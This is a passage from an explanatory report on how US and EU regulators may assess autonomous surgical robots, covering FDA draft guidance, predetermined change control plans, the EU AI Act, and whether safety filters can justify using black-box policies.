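In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what applications for robotically assisted surgical devices should contain. It covers system stability, delay, control of the instruments' motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Measurements of delay and motion control would also be useful evidence for a safety layer, because the switching distance calculated earlier depends on a 50-millisecond delay and a barrier filter depends on how closely the tip follows its commands.

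The draft applies to robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, although the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to them, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). A robot whose learned policy moves the instrument while a surgeon watches is hard to classify, because the surgeon supervises the robot but the policy determines its movements. Its manufacturer should ask the FDA whether the draft applies before relying on it.

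Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation (RAPS, *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*). The question about simulation matters most for safety layers because a team can run thousands of tests in a simulator but only a few in animals, and needs to know how much weight the FDA will give to the simulated tests.

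Autonomy can also change the type of application a manufacturer must submit. For a moderate-risk (Class II) device, the manufacturer can often use the 510(k) route and show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk (Class III) devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness directly. *Medical robotics* (2017), which introduced the six-level autonomy scale, predicted that some future robots might fall into Class III. Agler now warns developers that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval.

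Agler's list of new risks includes a machine error that takes effect before the user can interrupt it, which is the problem a fast safety filter addresses. But the mitigations on the slides are all forms of testing, such as bench tests, animal studies and algorithm validation. Agler also refers developers to the closed-loop guidance, which suggests that the FDA considers run-time protection too. Even so, a manufacturer should probably present a safety layer together with test results, not as a substitute for them.

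### The December workshop and the stroke robots

The FDA held a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 about the robots that its draft leaves out. It wanted to hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients about benefits and risks, according to its *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). The agenda included basic questions such as terminology, along with technical issues and future policy. The agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. It therefore has plenty of experience with surgical robots but much less with autonomous ones.

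The FDA has put AI and surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), so more guidance may follow. US agencies now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under a 2026 executive order, which may affect searches for these documents.

Autonomous surgical robots backed by ARPA-H, a US health research funder, may be an early test of any new rules. In August 2026 the agency announced up to $175.3 million over five years for such robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels, according to Medmarc.

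Stroke robots will be difficult to protect with the methods described so far. The instrument works inside the vessel, so a no-go zone can't keep it several millimetres from the wall. Limits on contact force would probably matter more, but they require measuring force accurately at the tip of a long, flexible device. Stopping is also a poor fallback, because the brain loses tissue while the clot remains.

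### The discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The examples concern medical advice, but the FDA also asks about AI agents that carry out several steps without human review. An AI control policy that moves a blade would rank high on both measures. A safety layer would reduce the harm from some wrong outputs but would not make the policy less independent.

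The FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation, loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. The device would first undergo benchmark tests, and the manufacturer would then confirm the results in clinical conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software runs during real care without affecting it. A surgical policy could run this way while a surgeon operates, and the safety layer could record which of the policy's commands it would have blocked. The main weakness of this test is that it would not show how the policy responds to the results of its own movements.

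The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This seems unwise for a robot that can cut an artery, because monitoring would detect a rare injury only after patients had suffered it. The approach would be more reasonable for errors that the safety layer reliably contains, since they would appear in the filter's log before anyone was hurt.

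None of this is policy yet. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) describes the paper as a framework for dialogue, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

### The European Union

In the EU, a surgical robot has to meet the Medical Device Regulation, and an independent organisation called a notified body assesses it. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess the device. A learned policy or learned monitor in a surgical robot would count as high-risk. A filter that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI, but the Medical Device Regulation still covers it.

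A safety layer is well suited to meeting several of the duties in the EU AI Act. People overseeing the system must be able to stop it in a safe state, and the system must keep logs. The Act also names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028. The next month it proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. A manufacturer therefore needs to check the text in force before planning an application.

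### Can the policy change while the layer stays fixed?

Developers would like to get the safety layer authorised once and then update the policy freely. The point from Hobbs and colleagues that a safety mechanism's verification outlasts the main controller gives this idea some support, but it applies only to parts of the layer that really don't depend on the learned component:

| Part of the layer | Still valid after retraining? | What to repeat |
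|---|---|---|
| Hardware stop and fixed caps | Yes | A brief check that they still work |
| Safety filter | Only if its error allowance is still large enough | Error measurements with the new policy and the filter on |
| Margin around the vessel | Only if the image model hasn't changed | Calibration on patients the new image model has not seen |
| Learned monitor | Not reliably | Calibration on runs of the new policy |
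| Fallback controller | Yes, from the states its proof covers | Tests of where in the task the new policy triggers it |

Even a layer that remains fully valid covers only some of the hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy steers towards a vessel in one of 100 operations, and the layer misses one in 1,000 of these errors. The policy also clips the wrong duct in one of 1,000 operations, which the layer can't detect. The combined risk is

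0.00001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. After an update, the policy steers towards the vessel twice as often and clips the wrong duct five times as often:

0.00002 + 0.005 ≈ 0.005

The risk is now about one in 200, although the layer works as before. An update can also make the robot less useful without making it less safe, since success varied widely between the policies run behind Hu and colleagues' filter.

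US rules allow a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and how they could affect risk. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA has issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices, but the surgeons' society SAGES notes that the underlying device classes date from a time when devices had fixed functions.

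For the needle robot, a plan might look like this:

1. The manufacturer may retrain the policy on more recordings of the same task, with the same instruments and camera.
2. The image model, filter, speed caps and fallback controller stay the same.
3. Each new version completes 3,000 varied runs in a simulator with the filter on, followed by a fixed number of runs on tissue.
4. The manufacturer releases it only if the tip never enters the no-go zone, task success doesn't fall and the filter doesn't have to intervene more often.
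5. If interventions increase in hospitals, the robot returns to the previous version.

The 3,000 runs would support a rate of boundary crossings below one in 1,000, but only in the simulator. This plan would not cover a new type of operation. It also would not cover a policy that keeps learning during surgery, because nobody could test each version before using it on the patient. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider specifies before the first assessment.

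Updates from outside suppliers are harder to plan for, because a company that supplies a robot's general-purpose model could change it without asking the manufacturer. The FDA is considering letting model developers describe their models to it in a confidential file, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device manufacturers would remain responsible for showing that their devices are safe. A manufacturer can avoid surprise updates by keeping a fixed copy of the model on the robot.

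Monitoring after release is also disputed. Device companies want the FDA to use its existing quality-system rules instead of creating a new framework, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

### Should surgical robots use black boxes at all?

In *Design for Interpretability*, Fiazza and Fiorini (2021) argue that designers of surgical robots should build systems whose decisions people can follow, instead of wrapping opaque models in checks. They would still allow neural networks, but only inside a structure made of understandable steps. They also say opaque models could help during development.

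Fiazza and Fiorini argue that existing standards mainly deal with harm from physical contact, whereas a highly autonomous surgical robot makes medical decisions that can also cause harm. If nobody can trace a bad decision to its origin, engineers can only compensate for its effects and may leave the cause in place. They also doubt that a surgeon can make up for an opaque model, because the surgeon often has no better information than the machine. In their view, designers can't add safety at the end by patching the boundary between robot and user.

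The example of the wrong duct supports their argument well, because no one could tell from a log of positions and forces why the robot selected that duct.

The case for putting a safety layer around an AI component is that a decision can be easy to follow and still be wrong. The Therac-25's fatal errors were in ordinary code, and SRT-H's planner gave its instructions in plain words but often picked the wrong correction. A filter that tracks a vessel's position independently of the policy can stop a movement towards the vessel even if nobody understands why the policy chose it. Banning black boxes could also rule out the policies that currently do best on soft tissue, although nobody has shown that an interpretable system couldn't match them.

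US regulators have not taken the strict view. In their closed-loop guidance, they accept that control algorithms differ in transparency and note that this affects which methods can verify them. Agler lists Moon Surgical's Maestro camera robot among the FDA's examples of AI-enabled devices.

The two approaches also overlap, because a well-designed safety layer would provide most of what Fiazza and Fiorini want. They want certification to verify that everyone can know in advance what the robot will do in any error condition. They also want independent checks on conclusions drawn from data, recovery plans prepared beforehand, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct each decision.

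Whether it is defensible to use a black-box AI component wrapped in a safety filter depends on the hazard. It is defensible for keeping the robot away from a known vessel, because the filter can check every command, but for choosing which duct to clip, it is defensible only if the surgeon confirms the choice first.
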